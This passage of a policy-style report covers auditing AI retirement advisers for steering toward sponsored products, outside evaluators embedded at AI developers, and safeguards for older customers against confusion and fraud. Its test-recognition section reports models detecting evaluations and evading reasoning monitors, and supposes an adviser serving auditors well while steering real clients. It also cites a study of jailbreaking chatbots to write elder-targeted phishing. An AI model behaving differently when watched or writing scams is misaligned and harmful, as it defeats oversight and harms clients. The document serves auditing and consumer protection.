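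Judges are more reliable on plain facts than on matters of interpretation. Three judges who read the same 1,000 replies found that the models had brought up a sponsored alternative in 42% to 47% of them. Their estimates of how often the models had concealed the sponsorship were 5%, 33% and 34%. It is therefore safer to ask a judge "Did the reply recommend this annuity, and for how much?" than "Was the advice fair?" In Ghate and colleagues' study, the judge agreed with human raters 76% of the time on a three-level scale, about as often as the raters agreed with each other, and 91% of the time on clear breaches.

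Even random mistakes by the judge make steering harder to detect. If the judge catches 90% of the recommendations for the partner's annuity and wrongly flags 5% of the other replies, a rise in the true recommendation rate from 10% to 15% appears as a rise from 13.5% to 17.75%. The auditor then needs about 1,140 conversations in each arm instead of 680.

### What testing from outside misses

An auditor with an ordinary account can check the adviser's facts and run the paired conversations, but some of the most important evidence is inside the company.

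| Record | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Operator's instructions and product menu | Switch the financial interest on and off, and see which products are missing |
| Revenue from each recommendation | Identify the profitable option, including payments from companies in the same group |
| Conversation logs | Check that the test clients resemble real ones, and find problems nobody thought to test |
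| Model versions and dates of changes | Know which product the results apply to |
| What clients did afterward | Count canceled annuities, withdrawn Social Security applications and surrender charges |

An outsider without the revenue records would not have known that revenue targets set the cash levels in Schwab's robo-adviser. Reuter and Schoar warn that automated advice can contain conflicts of interest that neither households nor regulators can see.

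An operator can change an adviser overnight, so an audit result should name the model version and date. The original sponsorship study implied that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight about 71% of the time, but Maier and colleagues measured 45%. They think the most likely reason is that the name "GPT-4o" covers several versions. The auditor should repeat a smaller test whenever the model, the instructions or the partners change.

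Outcomes are the hardest evidence to collect. Reuter and Schoar point out that the results of retirement advice take so long to appear that clients and researchers are slow to learn whether it was good. An application withdrawn within twelve months or an annuity canceled in the free-look period is an early warning, but many people will never notice a mistake. To judge outcomes fairly, the auditor also needs to compare them with what the same people would have done without the advice. An operator introducing a new feature could first give it to a random half of its users, so the auditor can compare how the two halves claim benefits and spend. Because the records contain health and financial details, the auditor should work with copies that leave out names and account numbers.

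### Models that recognize a test

OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the finished model is not enough: the model may detect that it is being tested, some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's own procedures.

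An adviser that recognizes an audit could recommend the best annuity to the auditor and the partner's annuity to everyone else. This could happen without anyone intending it. If the developer has trained the model on many tests that reward careful answers, the model may be more careful whenever a conversation looks like a test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the related point that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to do well on safety benchmarks.

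An audit should look as much like ordinary use as possible. A tidy profile with 14 labeled facts and a menu of 20 products looks like a test. Real customers make typing errors, forget to mention their spouse, and come back two days later with another question. The auditor can copy the style of real messages, use the same app as customers, connect test accounts with a plausible spending history, and spread the conversations over weeks and many accounts.

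The conversation logs allow two further checks. The auditor can mix real and test conversations and ask another model to tell them apart. If that model can, the adviser may be able to as well. The auditor can also compare how the adviser treats test clients and similar real customers. If the adviser recommends the partner's annuity to 10% of test clients but 15% of real ones, the operator should explain the difference. The auditor should publish the full method but keep the current test clients secret and replace them regularly so that developers can't train on them.

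### What regulators and companies do now

Regulators already test financial advice in two ways. They inspect firms' records, and they send people to pose as customers or ask real customers to share the advice they get.

In November 2021, the SEC's examiners reported on their inspections of firms that gave automated investment advice. Nearly all the firms received a letter listing deficiencies. Some had based their advice on clients' answers to very few questions, and some had no adequate way to check that their algorithms worked as intended. Examiners can demand internal records from a registered firm, but not from an unregistered chatbot developer.

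Britain's regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority, sent mystery shoppers to six large banks and building societies in 2012. The adviser gave unsuitable advice in 11% of the 231 visits, and in another 15% did not gather enough information to know whether the advice was suitable. The same year, the Australian regulator ASIC graded 64 examples of retirement advice given to real customers. It rated 39% of them poor and only 3% good, yet 86% of the customers thought they had received good advice. High ratings from users are therefore weak evidence that an AI adviser gives good advice. No regulator appears to have published a similar review of retirement advice from AI advisers.

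AI developers have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, although these evaluators study risks such as deception and sabotage rather than financial advice. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company gave the team equipment and workspace but can require it to redact certain sensitive findings. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would do similar work. Two of them published their terms, in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

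| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools, on terms like an employee's | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| What the company can hold back | Certain sensitive findings | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
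| What the evaluator can disclose | That the company made redactions, and whether they mattered | Which requests the company refused, and the effect on the conclusions | How redactions limited the conclusions |

Critics say that OpenAI's terms fall short of the employee-like access its chief executive promised in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can see the company's internal messages, and that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before talking in substance with employees who aren't on an approved list. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently. OpenAI told NPR that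 no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Redaction can weaken an audit even where access is good. METR could share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. An operator of a retirement adviser would have a weaker case for secrecy, because rivals would gain little from learning how often the adviser recommended a partner's annuity. The operator might still call its referral fees confidential. Before starting work, a retirement auditor should therefore secure the right to publish the steering effect, the size of the payments and any refusal of access.

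### Who should pay the auditor

An auditor chosen and paid by the operator has the same kind of conflict of interest as an adviser on commission, because the auditor could lose next year's contract over a harsh report. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

METR and Transluce deal with this by refusing payment. Transluce accepts only computing, equipment and workspace from OpenAI, and METR used free computing from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ties can matter too. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, another of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. OpenAI's rules for the program cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Donors can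 fund a few nonprofits that study the largest developers, but probably not yearly audits of every bank, insurer and app that offers retirement advice.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests another way to pay auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) compared factories that chose and paid their own pollution auditors with factories whose auditors were assigned at random. The assigned auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

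A financial regulator could set up the same system for AI advisers. It would charge operators a levy, assign the auditors itself and repeat a sample of the auditors' conversations. The levy should rise with the number of users, because a flat charge would fall hardest on small operators. In the United States, a regulator would also need authority over general chatbots, which it may not have while their legal status is unsettled.

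## Protecting older users from cognitive decline, exploitation and irreversible mistakes

An audit shows how an AI adviser treats clients in general, but a retiree who misunderstands a transaction or is on the phone with a scammer needs protection before the transaction goes through. Cognitive decline makes both situations more dangerous. It becomes more common with age, though most people don't have it at 79.

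### How financial ability changes with age

*The Age of Reason* (Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues, 2009) compared US borrowers of different ages in ten credit markets, including mortgages, car loans and credit card fees. Borrowers aged about 53 paid the least in interest and fees, after adjusting for differences such as credit risk.

In one market, home equity loans, researchers could identify the mistake behind the extra cost. Applicants had to estimate their home's value, and a wrong estimate could put them in a more expensive category. Borrowers aged 70 paid 0.36 percentage points more interest than those aged 50. Among borrowers who avoided the mistake, the gap was only 0.08 points. Borrowers aged 20 made the mistake even more often than those aged 70.

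Agarwal and colleagues think that experience grows with age while analytical ability declines, so people manage credit best in middle age. Comparing people born in different decades can't prove that ability declines with age, so they also used a survey that tested the same people repeatedly. On average, people remembered 6.2 words from a list of ten at age 51 and 3.0 at age 90. The share who could say how many people in 1,000 would catch a disease with a 10% risk fell from 79% at age 53 to 50% at age 90.

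People may not notice their own decline. *Old Age and the Decline in Financial Literacy* (Finke, Howe and Huston, 2017) found that scores on a test of basic financial knowledge fell steadily after 60, while confidence in making financial decisions did not. The researchers surveyed more than 3,850 people aged 60 and over and asked them 16 multiple-choice questions, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Cognitive declines + increased confidence = financial mistakes* (2016).

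How fast knowledge declines is less clear. Newswise reports that average scores fell by half between 65 and 85, while other accounts of the same study give a much slower fall of about 1% a year. UW-Extension's *Old Age and the Decline in Financial Literacy* (2017) points out that the study compared people of different ages instead of following the same people over time. Finke and colleagues argue that differences between generations probably don't explain the pattern, because scores fell at nearly the same rate among men, stockholders and college graduates. The FINRA Foundation's *Does Overconfidence Increase Financial Risk Taking in Older Age* cites some other research suggesting that people keep their financial knowledge in old age.

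Dementia can affect a person's finances years before a doctor diagnoses it. *Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias* (Nicholas, Langa and colleagues, 2021) linked the credit and medical records of 81,364 older Americans who lived alone. Six years before diagnosis, 7.7% of those who developed dementia had a payment at least 30 days late, compared with 7.3% of similar people who never developed it. Just after diagnosis, the figures were 7.9% and 6.9%. Late payments were not an early sign of arthritis, glaucoma or hip fractures.

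*The financial consequences of undiagnosed memory disorders* (Gresenz, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) found larger effects in a sample of 2.4 million people that included couples. A year before diagnosis, the chance of a late payment was 1.5 percentage points higher than normal, an increase of 19.5%. Having a partner only partly protected people. Nicholas and colleagues cite evidence that 80% of people who manage a couple's money keep doing so after a decline consistent with dementia.

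These differences are real but far too small to identify anyone. Suppose 5% of a bank's older customers are a year away from a dementia diagnosis. Based on the figures from Gresenz and colleagues, about 9.2% of them would have a late payment, compared with 7.7% of everyone else. A late payment therefore raises the chance that a customer is in this group from 5% to only about 6%.

Age is also a poor guide to an individual's ability. Agarwal and colleagues cite estimates that 6.5% of people aged 75 to 79 have dementia and 16% of those aged 71 to 79 have a milder impairment. More than three quarters of people in their late seventies have neither. A bank that blocked large transactions by everyone over 75 would take control away from many capable people, and it would miss a 58-year-old with early dementia. It could also stop a healthy 79-year-old from buying an annuity that would pay her bills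 for life.

### Strangers, relatives and legitimate services

Fraud against older people is growing quickly. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 201,266 complaints of internet crime from people aged 60 and over in 2025. They lost $7.75 billion, 59% more than in 2024. The FTC separately counted about $3 billion in losses for the same age group, up 25%. Adding the two totals could count some people twice.

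In the FTC's figures, the 6% of older fraud victims who lost $100,000 or more accounted for 70% of the losses, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). Investment scams alone took $1.06 billion, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*. Many victims never report a fraud, and the FTC's estimates of the true total range from about $13 billion to $119.5 billion. The range is so wide because nobody knows how often large losses go unreported, according to Novak (2026) in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*.

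In reports from 2023, the FTC found that adults aged 60 and over were less likely than younger adults to report losing money to fraud, so older people aren't necessarily easier to fool. But those who did report losses often lost much more, and older people tend to have more savings to lose.

The FBI connected AI to $352 million of the losses among people over 60, or less than 5%, but victims often can't tell whether a scammer used it. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen got chatbots to write scam emails and sent them to 108 older volunteers. About 11% fell for at least one. The experiment didn't include emails written by people, so it shows that AI-written scams can work on older adults but not that they work better than human-written ones. A small 2025 study of romance scams, *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, compared AI with humans, though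 not specifically with older people as targets. After a week of chatting, 46% of participants did what an AI agent asked, compared with 18% for a human.

Relatives, carers and friends also take money from older people. In 2023, AARP estimated that Americans over 60 lose $28.3 billion a year to financial exploitation, $20.3 billion of it to people they know. In banks' reports to the US Treasury, however, scams make up about 80% of suspected cases. This may be because bank staff find it easier to spot a scam than theft by a son who has his mother's permission to use her account.

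A legitimate service can cause the same loss without committing any crime. Each kind of harm calls for a different response.

| Source of harm | Example | What may help | What may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | A caller posing as a bank employee tells a widower to move his savings to a "safe" account | A delay, and a call from someone he trusts | Asking him whether the payment is genuine, if the caller has told him what to answer |
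| Relative or carer | A son with legal authority over his mother's account pays himself $2,000 a month | Regular statements to a second person | Asking the son |
| Legitimate service | An AI adviser recommends a life annuity to a man who will soon need nursing care | A check that the product suits him, and time to cancel | Fraud detection, because the insurer is licensed and the payment is genuine |

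### Existing protections

Banks, brokers and lawmakers designed the main protections for customers who deal with human staff.

| Protection | How it works | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted contact | US brokers must ask customers for the name of someone to call about suspected exploitation or the customer's health. The contact gets no power over the account | Customers can decline to name anyone |
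| Temporary hold | A US broker that reasonably suspects exploitation can delay a payment or trade for 15 business days, and for up to 55 with extensions. The customer must be 65 or over, or have an impairment | Confusion alone isn't enough, and brokers don't have to use the power |
| Immunity for reporting | A 2018 federal law protects financial firms and their trained staff from lawsuits if they report suspected exploitation of someone aged 65 or over in good faith | It doesn't require anyone to report, and may not cover a chatbot developer |
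| Durable power of attorney | A person authorizes someone to manage their money, and the authority continues if they lose mental capacity | Often nobody checks what the holder does |
| Free-look period | An annuity buyer can cancel for a refund within a few weeks. California gives buyers of 60 and over 30 days | The buyer has to notice the mistake in time |
| UK guidance on vulnerable customers | Financial firms should look for and respond to poor health, events such as bereavement, low financial resilience and low capability | It doesn't cover firms outside the regulator's authority |

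British banks can delay a payment for up to 72 extra hours when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Since October 2024, they have had to refund most people tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. They can't refuse a refund because the customer was careless if the customer's vulnerability made the scam harder to resist. These refund rules don't cover a retiree who loses money by following bad advice from a legitimate service.

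The best evidence of an effect is for holding suspicious transactions and reporting them. *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi) compared US states before and after the states gave financial professionals more power to stop suspected exploitation, and found that suspected cases fell modestly. The study relied on reports from financial firms, so it provides little evidence about abuse that nobody noticed. Training also seems to help. In a Virginia Tech evaluation of an AARP course for bank employees, trained staff saved customers about 16 times as much money as untrained staff.

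Trusted contacts, powers of attorney and free-look periods have much less evidence behind them. Researchers do not appear to have measured how much money any of the three saves older people, or tested any of these protections with an AI adviser.

### A 79-year-old asks for a $200,000 annuity

Suppose a 79-year-old widow has $260,000 in savings, receives $1,900 a month from Social Security and has monthly bills of $2,800. She tells an AI agent linked to her bank account, "Put $200,000 in the annuity so it's safe." She made the same request an hour ago. Both times she called the annuity a savings account, and she thinks she has only $200,000.

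The annuity would pay her $1,800 a month for life and nothing after her death. Her request could be sensible, because her income doesn't cover her bills. But the purchase would leave her with $60,000, and a year in a nursing home could use up nearly all of that even with the annuity payments. The agent can collect quotes and draft an application immediately, since neither commits her to anything, but it should not send the money yet.

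**A check of understanding.** The agent explains the purchase in a few short sentences and asks her to describe it in her own words. Doctors and nurses use the same method, called teach-back, to find out whether a patient has understood. Useful questions include:

- What happens to the $200,000 after you buy this?
- How much will you get each month, and for how long?
- If you needed $80,000 for care next year, where would it come from?
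- Did someone suggest this to you, or ask you to keep it private?

"Do you understand?" is a poor question because people can say yes without understanding. The agent should ask about the purchase rather than the date or the name of the president, because someone with a weak memory may still understand an annuity. It should ask a 45-year-old moving the same amount the same questions. When the widow answers that she can take the money out whenever she likes, the agent corrects her and plans to ask again another day, because she might only repeat the correction if it asked immediately.

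**A delay.** The agent tells her that the purchase will wait two weeks, and gives her the date. A delay is worthwhile if

p × c × L > d

Here p is the chance that she is making a serious mistake, c is the chance that the delay would catch it, L is what the mistake would cost and d is the cost of waiting. Waiting two weeks would cost her half a monthly payment, or $900, but she would earn about $370 in interest on her savings, so d is about $530. If a serious mistake would cost $50,000 and the delay has a 50% chance of catching it, waiting makes sense when p is above about 2%. Her answers suggest that p is much higher.

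The same formula gives a reason not to delay small payments. If paying a $150 electricity bill late would cost her $15, the delay is worthwhile only when the chance of a mistake is above 20%.

Agarwal and colleagues discuss advance directives, in which people decide, before they need help, how they want others to handle their finances. For example, a woman opening an account at 74 could name her daughter and a friend as contacts and agree that the bank may call either of them before any transfer above $50,000. If she later plans a purchase that large, the bank calls her daughter, tells her about the planned purchase, and asks her to talk to her mother. The bank doesn't reveal the mother's balance, and the daughter can't approve the purchase or redirect the money.

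The daughter also can't veto the annuity. If her mother buys it, the daughter may inherit up to $200,000 less, so she has a financial reason to object. Her concerns are useful evidence, but someone without a stake in the result should decide what to do about them.

A trained employee who earns nothing from the sale reviews the conversation and calls the widow on a number the bank already has. The employee asks her the same questions and listens for signs that someone is telling her what to say. If the widow understands the purchase and wants it, it should go ahead, even if the employee would have chosen differently.

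On the call, she says she wants enough each month to pay her bills. The employee points out that $100,000 would buy $900 a month, the amount she is short. She would keep $160,000, which together with her income would cover more than two years of nursing care. She can now explain that she won't get the $100,000 back, and she chooses the smaller annuity.

If she had still thought during the call that she could withdraw the money, the employee would have kept the purchase on hold and offered her help from someone independent. If she had mentioned that a man had phoned and told her to hurry, the employee would have reported the case to adult protective services, the state or local agency that investigates abuse.

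The bank keeps a record of her original request, her answers in her own words, the options it showed her, what each seller would earn, and the reason for the final decision. She gets a one-page version in large print with the last day she can cancel. The agent arranges a call for a week before that date, so that she doesn't have to remember the free-look period herself. If the advice turns out to be wrong, the record will also help her prove what the agent told her.

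### What an agent may do alone

Most transactions don't need five safeguards. A bank could base the level of protection on how easily the customer can undo the action and how much she could lose. The amounts and delays below are starting points that an operator would need to test.

| Action | If it is a mistake | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a rule, compare quotes, draft a form | No money has moved | Act alone |
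| Pay a regular bill, or move cash between the customer's own accounts | She can usually correct it within days | Act alone up to a monthly limit, and notify her |
| Sell investments in a taxable account | She can buy them back but may still owe tax | Act after she confirms the amount and the tax |
| Pay someone new more than $1,000 | The bank may not be able to recover the money | Act after a day's delay and a second confirmation |
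| Buy an annuity, claim Social Security or roll over a workplace account | She has a limited time to reverse it, or may not be able to | Prepare the forms; a person reviews them and she signs |
| Send cryptocurrency, or wire a large sum to a stranger | The money is usually gone | Never act alone |
| Change a trusted contact, a beneficiary or these limits | Someone could remove her protection and then take the money | Never act alone; the bank tells the existing contacts |

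The limits should apply to the monthly total as well as to each payment. Otherwise, a scammer could persuade her to send $900 a day for 50 days, a total of $45,000, without triggering the $1,000 rule. The bank should also build the limits into its payment system, not just into the agent's instructions. A model can misread an instruction, or a caller can talk the customer into typing a new one, but the payment system would still block any payment over the limits.

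A customer who needs to pay a hospital or replace a broken furnace in an emergency shouldn't have to wait for a two-week review. A person on call could approve a payment to a known hospital or contractor within hours. Scammers invent emergencies, so the bank should contact the recipient using details it found independently.

### When protection does harm

**False alarms.** Suppose a bank receives 10,000 requests for large transfers from older customers, and 200 involve exploitation or serious confusion. Its system catches 80% of those, or 160, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800, or 490. About three quarters of the 650 alarms are false. A short phone call is a reasonable response to an alarm that is usually wrong, but freezing the account is not. The bank should publish how many holds it places, how long they last and how many turn out to be unnecessary, and give customers a quick way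 to challenge them.

An AI adviser that talks to a retiree every week might notice repeated questions, missed bills or growing confusion before her family does. It could use that information to protect her, but its operator could also use it to choose whom to sell to. An operator that earns referral fees would profit most from customers who are easily persuaded. The safest approach is to use signs of confusion only to decide whether a particular transaction needs more care, and to keep them out of advertising, sales and insurance pricing. If she misunderstands an annuity, for example, the adviser should record the misunderstanding, not that she may have dementia, which it isn't qualified to diagnose.

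Some people may want more monitoring. A man whose mother had dementia might ask the agent to tell his sister if he starts missing bill payments. He should choose in advance what the agent looks for, whom it tells and how much it shares. The agent should message him first, because most late payments have causes other than dementia.

If AARP's estimate is right, people known to the victim take most of the money stolen from older people, and some of them will be trusted contacts. The US rule on temporary holds accounts for this by not requiring brokers to notify a contact they reasonably suspect of the exploitation. Naming two contacts from different households would help. Neither should be able to move money or receive the payment under review.

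An AI agent creates a new opportunity for abuse, because a grandson who knows a retiree's passcode can type requests in her name. The bank would see them coming from her usual phone and account. A call to her might expose him, unless he is in the room or can imitate her voice with AI. The largest transactions may therefore need a private video call or a visit to a branch.

A power of attorney makes the problem harder because the holder can legally give instructions, and an AI agent that accepted all of them would speed up misuse. A bank can still check that the document covers the transaction, question payments to the holder and send copies of statements to a second person the customer chose earlier.

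**Autonomy.** England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 is a useful guide to when to step in. It requires people to assume that an adult can make a decision unless there is evidence otherwise, and an unwise choice doesn't prove a lack of capacity. Capacity also depends on the decision. The widow might be able to manage her weekly shopping and choose who inherits her house, but not understand a surrender charge. The bank could then help her with the annuity and leave the rest of her finances alone.

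The hardest case is a customer who wants to cancel protections she chose earlier. Suppose she agreed at 74 to a two-week delay and a call to her daughter, but at 79 says she has changed her mind and finds both insulting. If the bank refuses, it holds her to a decision she made five years ago. But a scammer could get around the protections by persuading her to cancel them if the bank removes them as soon as she asks. The bank could compromise by delaying the cancellation for two weeks and having a trained employee talk with her privately. If she still wants to cancel and understands what she is giving up, the bank should remove the protections.
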